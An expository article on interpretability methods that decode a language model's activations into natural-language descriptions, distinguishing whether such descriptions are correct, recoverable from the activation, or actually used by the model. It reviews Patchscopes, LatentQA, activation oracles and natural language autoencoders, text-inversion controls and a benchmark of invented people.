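# Correctness and faithfulness of natural-language descriptions decoded from a model's activations

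## Three properties a decoded description can have

Activation verbalization techniques describe in ordinary language what a neural network's internal numbers contain. They are part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. A researcher feeds a list of numbers from inside one language model to another and reads the sentence the second model writes. The first is called the *source model* (or "target" or "subject" model in some papers), and the second is called the *verbalizer*.

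Natural-language descriptions of a model's activations are appealing because people can read a sentence but can't read several thousand decimals. But language models easily produce fluent sentences, whether or not those sentences are true, report something the activations contain, or concern something the source model goes on to use. Researchers have sometimes tested for one of these three properties and drawn conclusions about another.

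### How a vector gets into a second model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. These vectors, called embeddings, then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at every position, partly by using the vectors at earlier positions. The vector that the model computes at one layer for one token is an *activation*. By the middle of the stack, the activation at the last word of "The capital of Australia is" can encode much more than the word "is", including that the sentence is about a country, that a city's name should follow, and perhaps which city.

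The older way to find out what information an activation contains is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the activation $h$ and predicts one property chosen in advance, such as whether a film review is favourable. A linear probe computes $Wh + b$ and picks the label with the highest score. It needs labelled examples for training, and it can only answer with a label from its list.

A verbalizer is a language model that represents each token of its prompt as a vector. The researcher writes a prompt with a placeholder token, runs the verbalizer on it, and overwrites the placeholder's vector with the activation from the source model. The verbalizer then processes the rest of the prompt, using that vector as it would any word's, and continues the text.

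Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) describe the general method in *Patchscopes*. They run the source model on a source prompt and save the activation at one layer and one token. They then run the verbalizer on a target prompt such as "The capital of X is", replace the vector at X with the saved activation at a chosen layer, and let the computation continue. If the two models differ, a learned mapping can translate between their vectors. The verbalizer receives nothing else from the source prompt. They can ask a different question about the same activation by changing the target prompt, for example to "Tell me facts about X".

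Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed much the same method at about the same time. They prompt a model to summarise a message, but put a placeholder where the message should be and replace it with the activation. In their experiments with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, the placeholder appears five times, and the activation replaces all five copies at layer 3. The same model serves as both source and verbalizer, and it needs no further training.

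But a standard language model has not been trained to take a mid-layer activation in place of a word, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the decoding can distort or lose what the activation contained. Latent Interpretation Tuning trains the verbalizer to decode activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, built a dataset of 16,732 questions and answers about control prompts, which put the source model into a particular state. For example, one control prompt asks for a reply with a touch of triumphant hubris. The paired question is how the assistant will write, and the answer describes a tone of self-assured victory. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the source model. Pan and colleagues write the source model's layer 15 activations for the whole sequence into layer 0 of the verbalizer and fine-tune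 it to give the answer. For part of the data, they mask the activations of the control prompt so that the verbalizer can't simply recover the words of the instruction from those words' own activations.

Two later families of methods build on this. An *activation oracle* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*) is a verbalizer fine-tuned on a wider mix of tasks so that it can answer arbitrary questions about activations. The researchers rescale the activation to the length of the placeholder's vector and add it to that vector instead of overwriting it. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, uses no questions or answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a verbalizer together with a *reconstructor*, a model that turns a description back into an activation, and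 reward descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the original vector.

### Correct, recoverable, used

Suppose a source model computes an activation $h$ while processing an input text $x$. A verbalizer then generates a description $d$ from $h$, and $d$ makes a single claim, $p$.

- The description is *correct* if $p$ matches the facts. The facts may be those of the world or those of the text $x$, and it matters which.
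- The claim is *recoverable* if some stated reader, such as a particular probe or verbalizer, can predict it from $h$ better than it could without $h$. For a reader $R$ and a question $q$, the accuracy of $R(q, h)$ has to exceed the accuracy of $R(q)$ over many inputs on which the right answer varies.
- The claim is *used* if altering that information inside the source model changes the model's later computation or its output. If $h'$ is a copy of $h$ that differs in what it encodes about $p$, then a run with $h'$ in place of $h$ should come out differently.

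An invented example shows how much these properties can differ. Suppose a source model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and continues the input "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". A researcher takes the activation $h$ at the last token in a middle layer. In this example, $h$ encodes the country, the request for a capital and the city of Sydney, but nothing about Canberra. The table lists three descriptions that a verbalizer might produce.

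| Description | Correct? | Recoverable from $h$? | Used for the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | Yes, about the world | No | No |
| "Sydney" | No, about the world | Yes | Yes |
| "The text is in English" | Yes, about the text | Yes | Possibly not |

As in the entry for "Canberra", a verbalizer can produce a word that the vector does not contain, because it is itself a language model and probably knows national capitals. It can pick up "Australia" and "capital" from $h$ and supply "Canberra" from its own weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the insertion can add information, so their method shows what a model can decode *with the help of* that computation and does not guarantee that the activation stored all of it. Chen and colleagues noticed a milder form. Their verbalizer might write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction when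 the activation held only "Mount Everest" and the model added the rest by continuing its own sentence.

Their remedy is a relevancy score for each word of the description. The score is the word's probability with the activation inserted minus its probability without the activation, given the same preceding words. A word that the verbalizer would have written anyway scores near zero. This is a sensible way to remove "is a popular tourist attraction", but it would not remove "Canberra". Inserting a vector that encodes Australia makes "Canberra" far more likely, so the word scores high even though the vector contains only the country.

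The definition of recoverability has the same problem. A reader that has already learned geography predicts "Canberra" better with $h$ than without it, because it recovers the country from $h$. Testing whether it also recovers which city the source model represents as the capital requires activations in which that city varies. One could get these by running the same input through a twin of the source model that learned the right answer. The reader is extracting something about the capital from the activation if it answers "Sydney" for the source model and "Canberra" for the twin, but not if it answers "Canberra" for both.

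"Better than without it" also depends on the baseline, which can be a reader that sees only the question or one that also sees the input text. "The text is in English" can help only the first reader, because the second can already see what language the text is in. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, use *privileged* only for information that one can get by inspecting a model's internal state but not from outside, for instance by prompting. "Sydney" is not privileged in this sense either, as long as the source model says "Sydney" when asked. It would become privileged if training had taught the model not to reveal it.

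### The claim and the report of the claim

The word "Sydney" alone can stand for the content $p$, "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which is false, or for a report, "the source model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia", which is true. With "Canberra" instead, the content is true and the report is false.

Checking a description against an atlas tests its content, meaning whether what it says about the world is true. A researcher who wants to understand the source model needs to know whether the report is true, meaning whether the model represents what the description says it does. When the source model has its geography right, the two verdicts agree, so the atlas can't distinguish a verbalizer that reads the capital from $h$ from one that reads only "Australia" from $h$ and supplies the capital itself.

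"Correct" is also ambiguous because it can mean correct about the input text or correct about the world. If the input is instead a travel blog that calls Sydney the capital of Australia, the description "the text names Sydney as the capital" is correct about the text, but the sentence it reports is false about the world. Most checks of free-form descriptions test correctness about the text, even where their wording suggests correctness about the world. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on training NLAs from deliberately bad starting points, calls a statement "plausible" if it is objectively true about the world. But its example is the claim that a passage about greyhounds is about dogs, and a language model grades each claim against the text, so the post measures correctness about the input. It avoids the word "true" because that could suggest that a description is accurate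 to the computation inside the model, for which there is no ground truth in the post.

### What follows from what

A correct description doesn't necessarily have either of the other two properties, as the "Canberra" example shows. The "Sydney" example shows that a recoverable description can be incorrect, at least when correctness is judged against facts about the world.

According to Barez and colleagues, information can be recoverable from an activation without being used, because an activation can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer reads. The language of the text could be an example. "Sydney" is spelled the same in English, French and German, so changing what $h$ encodes about the language might not change the answer. For a prompt about the capital of Austria, however, the language determines whether the answer is "Vienna" or "Wien". Whether information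 is used therefore depends on the output in question, and the same information can affect the answer to one prompt but not another.

It is also easier to show that the source model used a piece of information than to show that it didn't. If altering only that information changes the answer, the model was relying on it. But an unchanged answer does not prove that the information was unused, because the model may have had a second copy elsewhere or another route to the same output.

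The implication from use to recoverability is partly right. If changing a piece of information inside the source model changes the answer, the model must encode that information somewhere. But $h$ is one vector, at one layer and one token, and the information may be elsewhere. Ghandeharioun and colleagues show how much the layer matters. They fed Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, the words "Diana, Princess of Wales", took the activation at the last position from successive layers, and had the same model describe each. The descriptions from layers 1 and 2 were of a country in the United Kingdom, and the one from layer 4 was of a title held by female sovereigns and consorts. Diana herself did not appear until layer 6. A researcher who looked only at layer 2 could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had failed to identify her.

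Even at the right layer, the information may be in a form that the chosen reader cannot extract. If a probe fails, the property may be absent or the probe may be too weak. Barez and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible probe may also compute a property itself from other information in the activation, even if the activation does not encode that property in any interesting sense. One check, which they credit to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real labels. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels, its success comes from its own capacity.

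This problem is especially serious when the reader is a verbalizer. In one experiment, *Patchscopes* compared two ways of naming a company's chief executive from GPT-J's activation at the company's name. A linear probe averaged 5.0% accuracy and the Patchscope 47.8%. Part of the gap arose because the probe had few training examples and the Patchscope got credit if the right name appeared for any choice of the layer at which the vector was inserted. The accuracy figures fit two explanations for the rest. The activation may have contained the name in a form too complex for a linear probe, or it may have contained only the company's identity, and the verbalizer, which was also GPT-J, supplied the name from what it had learned in training.

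### The word "faithful"

Interpretability researchers used the word *faithful* for part of this before anyone built a verbalizer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, meaning how convincing the interpretation is to people (the post on NLAs uses the word differently). Their standard example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness is an explanation written after the fact by a component that learned from examples of good explanations. They think an interpretation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome, and give the example of a judge who trusts an explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

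Two of their rules for evaluation apply directly to verbalizers. The first is that a test of faithfulness should not rely on people's judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The second is that the test should not use answer keys supplied by people, because a model's mistakes need interpreting as much as its successes, and an answer key is based on an assumption about what the model should have done. For the Sydney model, an answer key with "Canberra" as the correct answer would give a lower score to a description that reports what the model used than to one that does not.

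Of the three properties, use comes closest to this definition, and a description is faithful in the corresponding sense if it reports information that the source model uses. This is a weaker requirement than Jacovi and Goldberg's, because a description can accurately name one part of a reasoning process and leave out the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any interpretation of a complex model will be strictly faithful, since an interpretation is an approximation and loses information. They call instead for a graded notion, under which a method could be faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input.

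Papers on verbalization use "faithful" more loosely, and readers often have to check the experiment to learn which property is meant. Chen and colleagues tested their method on 3,400 descriptions of scenes from text-based games. The verbalizer received the activation at the last mention of an object and had to choose between two possible states of that object. It was correct 60% to 80% of the time, where guessing would be correct about half the time, and it roughly matched a linear probe trained on 100 examples. They conclude that the descriptions are "faithful to the information represented in embeddings". The experiment supports this as a claim about recoverability, but it did not test whether the source model ever used the object's state.

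Li and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg for the term, but they test whether descriptions convey the source model's own knowledge rather than the verbalizer's, which again concerns what a reader can get out of the activation. Barez and colleagues use both senses in their survey. When they discuss probes, they call an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's actual computation. When they discuss LatentQA, they worry that a verbalizer may rebuild the input text and answer from that without having "faithfully analysed" the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use another sense when they describe the false claims in NLA descriptions as "thematically faithful to the context", meaning that the topic is right but the details are wrong. For example, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions but who belongs to the dynasty it discusses.

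## Factual questions answered as well without the activations

In a common test of verbalizers, called feature extraction, researchers give the verbalizer activations from a text that mentions, say, a country, and ask for that country's currency. A language model that reads the same text can answer the same question, so a high score is little evidence that the verbalizer found the currency inside the source model until someone measures how well such a model does without the activations. Li and colleagues measured this for Patchscopes and for Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), Pan and colleagues' method for training a verbalizer.

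### The benchmark

The questions come from a collection of facts by Hernandez and colleagues. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (United States, currency, dollar). The verbalizer receives activations from a text about the subject, plus a prompt that states the relation, and has to supply the object. Li and colleagues used six relations: a country's currency (128 examples), the country a food comes from (36), the position an athlete plays (1,344), the sport an athlete plays (1,088), the company behind a product (864) and the constellation a star belongs to (176).

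In one example, activations from the fragment "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin," replace x in the prompt "The official currency of x". A sample output from LIT named the New Zealand fifty-cent coin as the official currency of New Zealand. When the prompt was "The monetary unit of x", LIT gave the New Zealand dollar. Patchscopes, which receives the activation of only one token, produced text about the dirham of the United Arab Emirates.

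An answer counts as correct if the object appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens the verbalizer generates, ignoring case. This rule allows for free wording but favours short answers, because a chat model that starts with a preamble can run out of tokens before it gives its answer. It can also count accidental matches as correct. In a related test, Li and colleagues checked a rare "correct" answer from Patchscopes and found that the matching string was part of a longer, unrelated word.

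All the experiments used two models with about eight billion parameters each, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral's Ministral-8B-Instruct. In the main experiments, the same model was both source and verbalizer. For the text-only baseline, that model received the input text and the question together as an ordinary prompt.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues had not run such a baseline when they tested Patchscopes on these facts. They kept only the examples for which GPT-J, their source model, produced the right object within 20 tokens of an ordinary text prompt. This was reasonable because they wanted to know whether a fact that the model can state can also be decoded from the subject's activation in isolation. But it means that GPT-J with that prompt would have scored 100%, so no decoder could have recovered more of these facts than prompting would.

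### Thirty-two attempts at one question

Li and colleagues inserted an activation from one layer of Llama into each of the model's 32 layers in turn. As in the original Patchscopes experiments, they counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the 32 continuations gave the right answer. They repeated this for source layers 1 to 15 and averaged the 15 accuracies, which took 2,880 runs over the six relations. LIT inserts activations at one fixed layer, so it had one attempt per source layer.

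Extra attempts can raise a score a lot. If each continuation independently had a 2% chance of containing the right word, at least one of 32 would contain it with probability $1 - 0.98^{32}$, or about 48%. Real continuations of the same prompt resemble one another, so the true gain is probably smaller. Li and colleagues checked the effect on invented people with randomly assigned favourite sports. A text-only Llama with 32 attempts named the right sport for 19% of them, compared with 24% for Patchscopes.

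When Li and colleagues allowed Patchscopes only one attempt, from layer 15 into the first layer, its accuracy on the six relations fell from 0.21–0.73 to 0.06–0.16. Some of that drop may be due to a poor choice of layers rather than the loss of lucky guesses. The method was also unstable, as Llama's average over the six relations was 0.38 when the runs went to separate processors in parallel and 0.49 when the released code executed them one after another. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to non-determinism and conclude that trained verbalizers are more dependable.

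### Scores with and without activations

Neither LIT nor Patchscopes beat a baseline model given only the text. On Llama, LIT averaged 0.64, Patchscopes 0.38 and the baseline 0.64. On Ministral, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68.

These averages give every relation equal weight, so the 36 examples about foods count as much as the 1,344 about athletes' positions. On Llama, LIT was significantly better than the baseline at naming athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59), and significantly worse on foods (0.45 against 0.58). When all 3,636 examples are pooled, LIT scores about 0.71 and the baseline about 0.66. On Ministral, the baseline stays ahead after pooling, at about 0.69 against 0.66. So the claim that LIT has no advantage holds for Ministral with either average, but for Llama it depends on which one is used.

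Gaps of this size are hard to interpret because the scores also depend on how the question is phrased. With activations from layer 15, four paraphrases of the prompts lowered LIT's accuracy by 4.4 points on average. For the food questions, changing "The birthplace of origin for x" to "The birthplace of x" cut performance by up to 60%.

The verbalizer may still need the activations, since it can't name the currency of x without knowing what x is. Li and colleagues also trained a Ministral verbalizer on activations from Llama, and its accuracy on the six relations ranged from 0.00 to 0.20, although Ministral averages 0.68 when given the text. Given the activations of a fragment about paella and the Balearic Islands, it answered that the dish comes from Japan. They acknowledge that inadequate training may be the cause. Still, the contrast suggests that the Llama verbalizer, which does well,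 gets at least the subject from the activations. The benchmark doesn't show whether it also gets the object from them or supplies it from its own weights, as in the "Canberra" example.

### Answering from reconstructed text

*Text inversion* is the reconstruction of the input text from activations. A verbalizer that could do this, explicitly or not, could answer any question that a reader of the text could answer, without revealing anything about how the source model had interpreted the text. Li and colleagues tested whether text inversion alone could produce the scores they had seen.

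1. They ran Llama on 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a large collection of text from the web, and trained a second model, the inverter, to write out each passage from Llama's layer 15 activations.
2. They ran Llama on the feature-extraction texts, which the inverter had not seen in training, and had the inverter reconstruct those texts from layer 15.
3. They gave the reconstruction and the question to another copy of Llama, which received no activations, and graded its answer by the 20-token rule.

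One inverter received the activations of all the tokens in the text, to match LIT. Its reconstructions were almost verbatim, with a BLEU score of 95 (BLEU measures how much the word sequences overlap with the original, from 0 to 100). Others received only the last token's activation, to match Patchscopes. The better of these, built on the T5-Base model, had a BLEU score of 13. It tended to get the type of text right and the details wrong. For example, it turned "is the sister of Percy Snow and Eric Snow" into a sister of Michael Swan and Joe Swan.

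The table gives the accuracies for Llama. In the two "rebuilt text" columns, an ordinary Llama answers from the inverter's output.

| Relation | Original text only | LIT | Rebuilt text, all tokens | Patchscopes | Rebuilt text, one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Food's country | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
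| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

With all tokens available, the rebuilt text does as well as the original on every relation, as expected from a near-verbatim copy. Compared with LIT, it does significantly better on foods, about the same on currencies, companies and constellations, and significantly worse on both athlete relations. An inverter trained on layer 7 gave nearly the same accuracies, so the text is not specific to layer 15.

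On Llama, LIT restricted to layer 15 still scores 0.83 on sports and 0.68 on positions, figures that do not quite support Li and colleagues' claim that inversion always does better once both approaches use a single layer. The verbalizer may be reading something about athletes from Llama's activations that the text-only approach misses, or the 20-token rule may be penalising the ordinary Llama for long answers, as Li and colleagues suspect it does in general. On Ministral, by contrast, the rebuilt text scores higher than LIT on sports (0.83 against 0.78) and lower only on positions (0.55 against 0.59).

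With one token, the rebuilt text does better than Patchscopes on currencies, foods and companies but much worse on athletes and constellations, when Patchscopes gets 32 attempts. When Patchscopes gets only one attempt, from layer 15 into the first layer, the rebuilt text does better on every relation except constellations, where both score close to zero.

The one-token result is a weaker control than it looks. From "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", the T5 inverter produced "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and an inverter built on Llama produced a team's move to the Toyota Center. Pizza Hut Park was a football stadium in Texas, but the fragment does not mention this. The inverters may have inferred a sports venue from the phrasing, or Llama may have added that knowledge to the activation. Li and colleagues consider it unlikely that reconstructions carry such extra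 information, because they trained the inverters to reproduce the text exactly. But an inverter that can't recover the exact words can still guess them better by using other information in the activation, including what the source model knows about the subject. The comparison with the original text does not have this problem.

### What equal scores can show

The benchmark cannot show that a verbalizer has privileged access to the source model, because prompting the source model with text alone gives the same answers at about the same rate. The text-only baseline is enough to support this conclusion.

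The inversion test shows that Llama's activations contain the text and that the text is enough to answer most of the questions. It does not show that LIT or Patchscopes inverts text, because Li and colleagues built their own inverter for the test, and another network may use the same activations differently. They rightly present inversion only as a viable alternative explanation.

They also say they would expect verbalizers that exploit privileged knowledge to beat the baseline. That is true only if the source model encodes facts that it fails to state when asked. There is little reason to think it does for currencies and constellations, so a perfect verbalizer would report the same object that Llama gives when prompted. Scores should therefore be equal whether the verbalizer reads Llama's answer from the activations or recovers the input text and answers from its own knowledge.

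The following illustration, with invented numbers, makes the ambiguity explicit. Let $r$ be the share of answers that a verbalizer reads from the activation, meaning that it reports the object the source model has encoded there. Let $a$ be the accuracy of those answers, and $g$ the accuracy of the rest, which the verbalizer guesses from its own knowledge. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = r \cdot a + (1 - r) \cdot g.$$

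A score of 0.64 is consistent with a verbalizer that never reads the source model's answer ($r = 0$, $g = 0.64$). It is also consistent with $r = 0.5$, $a = 0.68$ and $g = 0.60$, since $0.34 + 0.30 = 0.64$, and with $r = 1$ and $a = 0.64$. The score alone therefore can't determine $r$, the unknown that matters for interpretability.

Accuracy can rank a verbalizer that reveals nothing about the source model above one that reports the source model's answers perfectly. Suppose the source model is right about 70% of the facts in a test. A verbalizer that always reports the source model's answer will score 70%, because it repeats the source model's errors. Another verbalizer might ignore the activation, take the subject from the text, and score 85% by answering from its own training.

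A better test would grade the verbalizer against the source model's own answers, on questions where the two models disagree. Under the illustration's assumptions, and if the verbalizer reads the activations accurately, the share of these questions on which it gives the source model's answer estimates $r$ directly. Li and colleagues propose such a dataset, and they built a version of the test by teaching a source model facts about invented people.

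One can also keep the text fixed and change the source model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when three fine-tuned versions of a model processed the same text, the verbalizer gave three different answers, which text inversion cannot explain.

### Activation oracles and nearby words

Text inversion is an especially serious worry for activation oracles because much of their training is direct practice at recovering text. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) point out in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* that in about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples, the oracle's task is to identify words before or after the position of an activation. If an oracle's output then describes the source model as uncertain about modular arithmetic, and the words "modular arithmetic" appear just before the activation, a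 researcher can't tell whether the oracle detected uncertainty or recovered the words.

One experiment tested whether the oracle could classify, from activations, whether the source model, Qwen3-32B, was reasoning about a complete problem or one with a key quantity missing. The researchers picked 54 neutral phrases that occurred in both kinds of reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle about activations from the same phrase in each. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave both sets of activations the same classification.

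In another experiment, they edited the source model's reasoning so that it backtracked on a step for a different reason, but kept the words at the tested position the same. In one case, the original reasoning checked 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit. The oracle's answer changed accordingly, but "units digit" appeared immediately before the tested words. Across 15 edited cases, every correct update repeated a keyword from just before the tested position. This is more direct evidence of text recovery than the experiment with inverters because it concerns the oracle's own answers, though 15 cases is not many.

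The conference version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends two standard checks: testing the oracle on tasks where recovering the text doesn't help, and running it without activations. Running it without activations identifies questions that the oracle can answer from its own weights. It does not detect text inversion, because the oracle can't recover the text without activations.

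### Training against text inversion

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) address both training and evaluation in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They argue that the LatentQA questions in the original training data encourage the wrong behaviour. Those questions ask for details of a complicated prompt, and when the activations don't contain those details, the oracle can learn little except to recover text or guess.

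Their replacement starts from the source model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits this reasoning into a first part and a continuation, then writes a question about the continuation. The oracle receives activations from the first part only. Sonnet is instructed to choose a question that is hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Both conditions depend on Sonnet's judgement of what activations might contain.

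Bauer and colleagues made three other changes. For predicting nearby words, they replaced ordinary web text with text generated by the source model. They reason that one can often continue web text from what came before, whereas the source model's own next words depend on what it is representing. They also supplied activations from five adjacent layers, 21 to 25, instead of one, and doubled the strength with which the activation enters the oracle.

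*Building Better Activation Oracles* measures the effect of its changes to the recipe with AObench, a set of tests for activation oracles meant to be robust to text inversion. The original recipe had a combined score, adjusted for chance, of 0.244. Changing only the question dataset raised it to 0.310, and changing only the source of the text raised it to 0.274. All the changes together raised it to 0.435. The score for avoiding unsupported claims rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and the score for giving specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The paper calls the capability gains marginal and the usability gains substantial. The benefit of the extra layers is less clear, since they add about 0.05 in the full results but the conference abstract reports no substantial benefit on downstream tests.

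The combined score measures more than resistance to text inversion. In one of its tests, the oracle must give the numbers in an equation from the equation's activations, and in another it must identify the text's subject area. An oracle that got better at recovering text would improve on both. The most direct test of the problem supplies activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. Bauer and colleagues call this test relatively clean and report a significant improvement on it. An oracle that recovered only the tokens it was given would fail, but a token's activation also carries information about earlier text, so an oracle that recovered some of that text would pass.

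Accuracy can also understate how much information an oracle has. Oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle whether the source model was being sycophantic, that is, telling users what they wanted to hear, its accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. Yet the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" ranked a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time, so they contained information that its answers did not show. Their accompanying post, *Building better activation oracles*, adds that asking whether a response is "somewhat sycophantic" instead of "sycophantic" can change accuracy by 20 percentage points.

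Another experiment compared an oracle with a model that reads the text. Both were asked why Qwen3-8B was about to go back on a step in its reasoning, and a judge graded the answers out of 5. The original oracle averaged 1.26 with the activation of the final token, 1.94 with those of the last 20 tokens and 2.10 with those of the last 50. An ordinary Qwen3-8B with the full text scored about the same as the oracle with 20 tokens, and therefore lower than the oracle with 50.

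But the oracle had special training and the ordinary Qwen did not, so its lead may have come from that training rather than from the activations. A fairer baseline would be a text-only model trained on the same questions and given all the text up to the position of the activation. Bauer and colleagues mention in a footnote that they ran one early in the project and it performed similarly to the oracle, though they are too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. There is good reason to expect this result, because the text-only model is a copy of the source model and can compute much the same activations from the same text. If the result held on every task, they write, oracles would still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains and for auditing models that differ from the oracle, but they would be no better than a text-only model at monitoring.

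## Invented people: whose knowledge the description reports

When a verbalizer correctly names New Zealand's currency, we can't tell which model supplied the answer, because the source model and the verbalizer have both learned the fact. Li and colleagues removed this overlap by teaching a source model facts about invented people, using a dataset they call PersonaQA. The verbalizer never sees these facts, and the source model's prompt contains only a person's name, so the verbalizer can answer correctly only by getting the fact from the activations or by guessing.

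### Three sets of invented facts

PersonaQA has 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts in all. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Ministral on these texts. At test time, the fine-tuned source model processes "My name is" followed by a person's name. The verbalizer receives the activations and completes a prompt such as "The favorite sport of x". The LIT verbalizer has had only its usual LatentQA training, and the Patchscopes verbalizer has had none. The scoring is the same as for the factual questions, including the 32 attempts for Patchscopes.

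The dataset comes in three versions, which leave less and less room for guessing.

| Version | Example | What could help a verbalizer guess |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket and biryani | Associations with the name |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing and asado | How common each answer is |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes Zephyrball | Almost nothing |

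In the plain version, the attributes suit the names, so a verbalizer that has learned nothing about this particular Mohammad Aziz can still guess Pakistan and cricket. Shuffling the attributes among the people breaks their link to the names, but guessing a popular sport will still be right for some of them. The fantasy version uses invented words for both names and attributes.

Li and colleagues tested whether the source model, Llama, had learned the fantasy facts by giving it a name and an opening such as "is from" and letting it continue. Its accuracy ranged from 50% for board games to 92% for music genres. Without the fine-tuning, accuracy was zero for every attribute.

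### Answers that follow the name

On the fantasy version, LIT and Patchscopes scored 0.00 on all six attributes with both Llama and Ministral. On the plain version, LIT named the right country for 72% of the people with Llama, compared with 36% for a text-only model, and for all of them with Ministral. But shuffling the facts reduced LIT's accuracy on countries to 3% with Llama and 1% with Ministral.

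Li and colleagues then used the plain facts to grade answers from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, and vice versa. The table gives LIT's accuracies for Llama.

| Attribute | Source learned plain facts, plain key | Source learned shuffled facts, shuffled key | Source learned shuffled facts, plain key | Source learned plain facts, shuffled key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
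| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Music genre | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

The source model had learned countries that didn't suit people's names, such as France for Mohammad Aziz. Across all the people, the verbalizer LIT gave the country that suited the name 94% of the time and the country the source model had learned 3% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer is better at answering from its own knowledge than at reporting the source model's.

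The last column also provides a control that they don't discuss. A source model trained on the plain facts has never seen the shuffled ones, so any match with the shuffled key is luck. LIT averages 4.0% with that model and 3.5% with the source model that learned the shuffled facts. Patchscopes averages 11% and 12%, respectively. Teaching the source model the shuffled facts made essentially no difference to how often either method reported them.

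The origin of the stereotyped answers is less clear. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) attributes them to the verbalizer's own processing rather than the source model's. But the source model is also a Llama, and it had probably learned which names are common in Pakistan long before it was fine-tuned. Its activations for "Mohammad Aziz" may encode a South Asian name, or even Pakistan itself. If the verbalizer is reading that information, it is reporting the source model's older associations and missing the recently planted facts.

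### Verbalizers that have learned the invented facts

If failure comes from a mismatch in knowledge, teaching the verbalizer about the fantasy world should help. Li and colleagues tested this with a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people, with at most ten possible values per attribute. The source model, Llama, learned about all 200 people. The verbalizer learned about 160 of them before its LatentQA training, and the test covered the other 40. For comparison, they trained a logistic probe for each attribute on the source model's activations for the same 160 people.

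They also tried the opposite mismatch. The source model was an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the fantasy facts, and they kept the verbalizer that had been trained on them. The table gives both sets of results, along with how well the fine-tuned source model recalled the facts when prompted in text.

| Attribute | Source model's own recall | Probe | LIT | Patchscopes | LIT, untaught source | Patchscopes, untaught source |
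|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Food | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Music genre | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Sport | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Board game | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Li and colleagues infer from the first set of results that a verbalizer's success may depend more on having the same knowledge as the source model than on decoding that model's activations. They infer from the second set that the verbalizer outputs its own knowledge, because a verbalizer that accurately translated the activations of an untaught source model should have scored zero.

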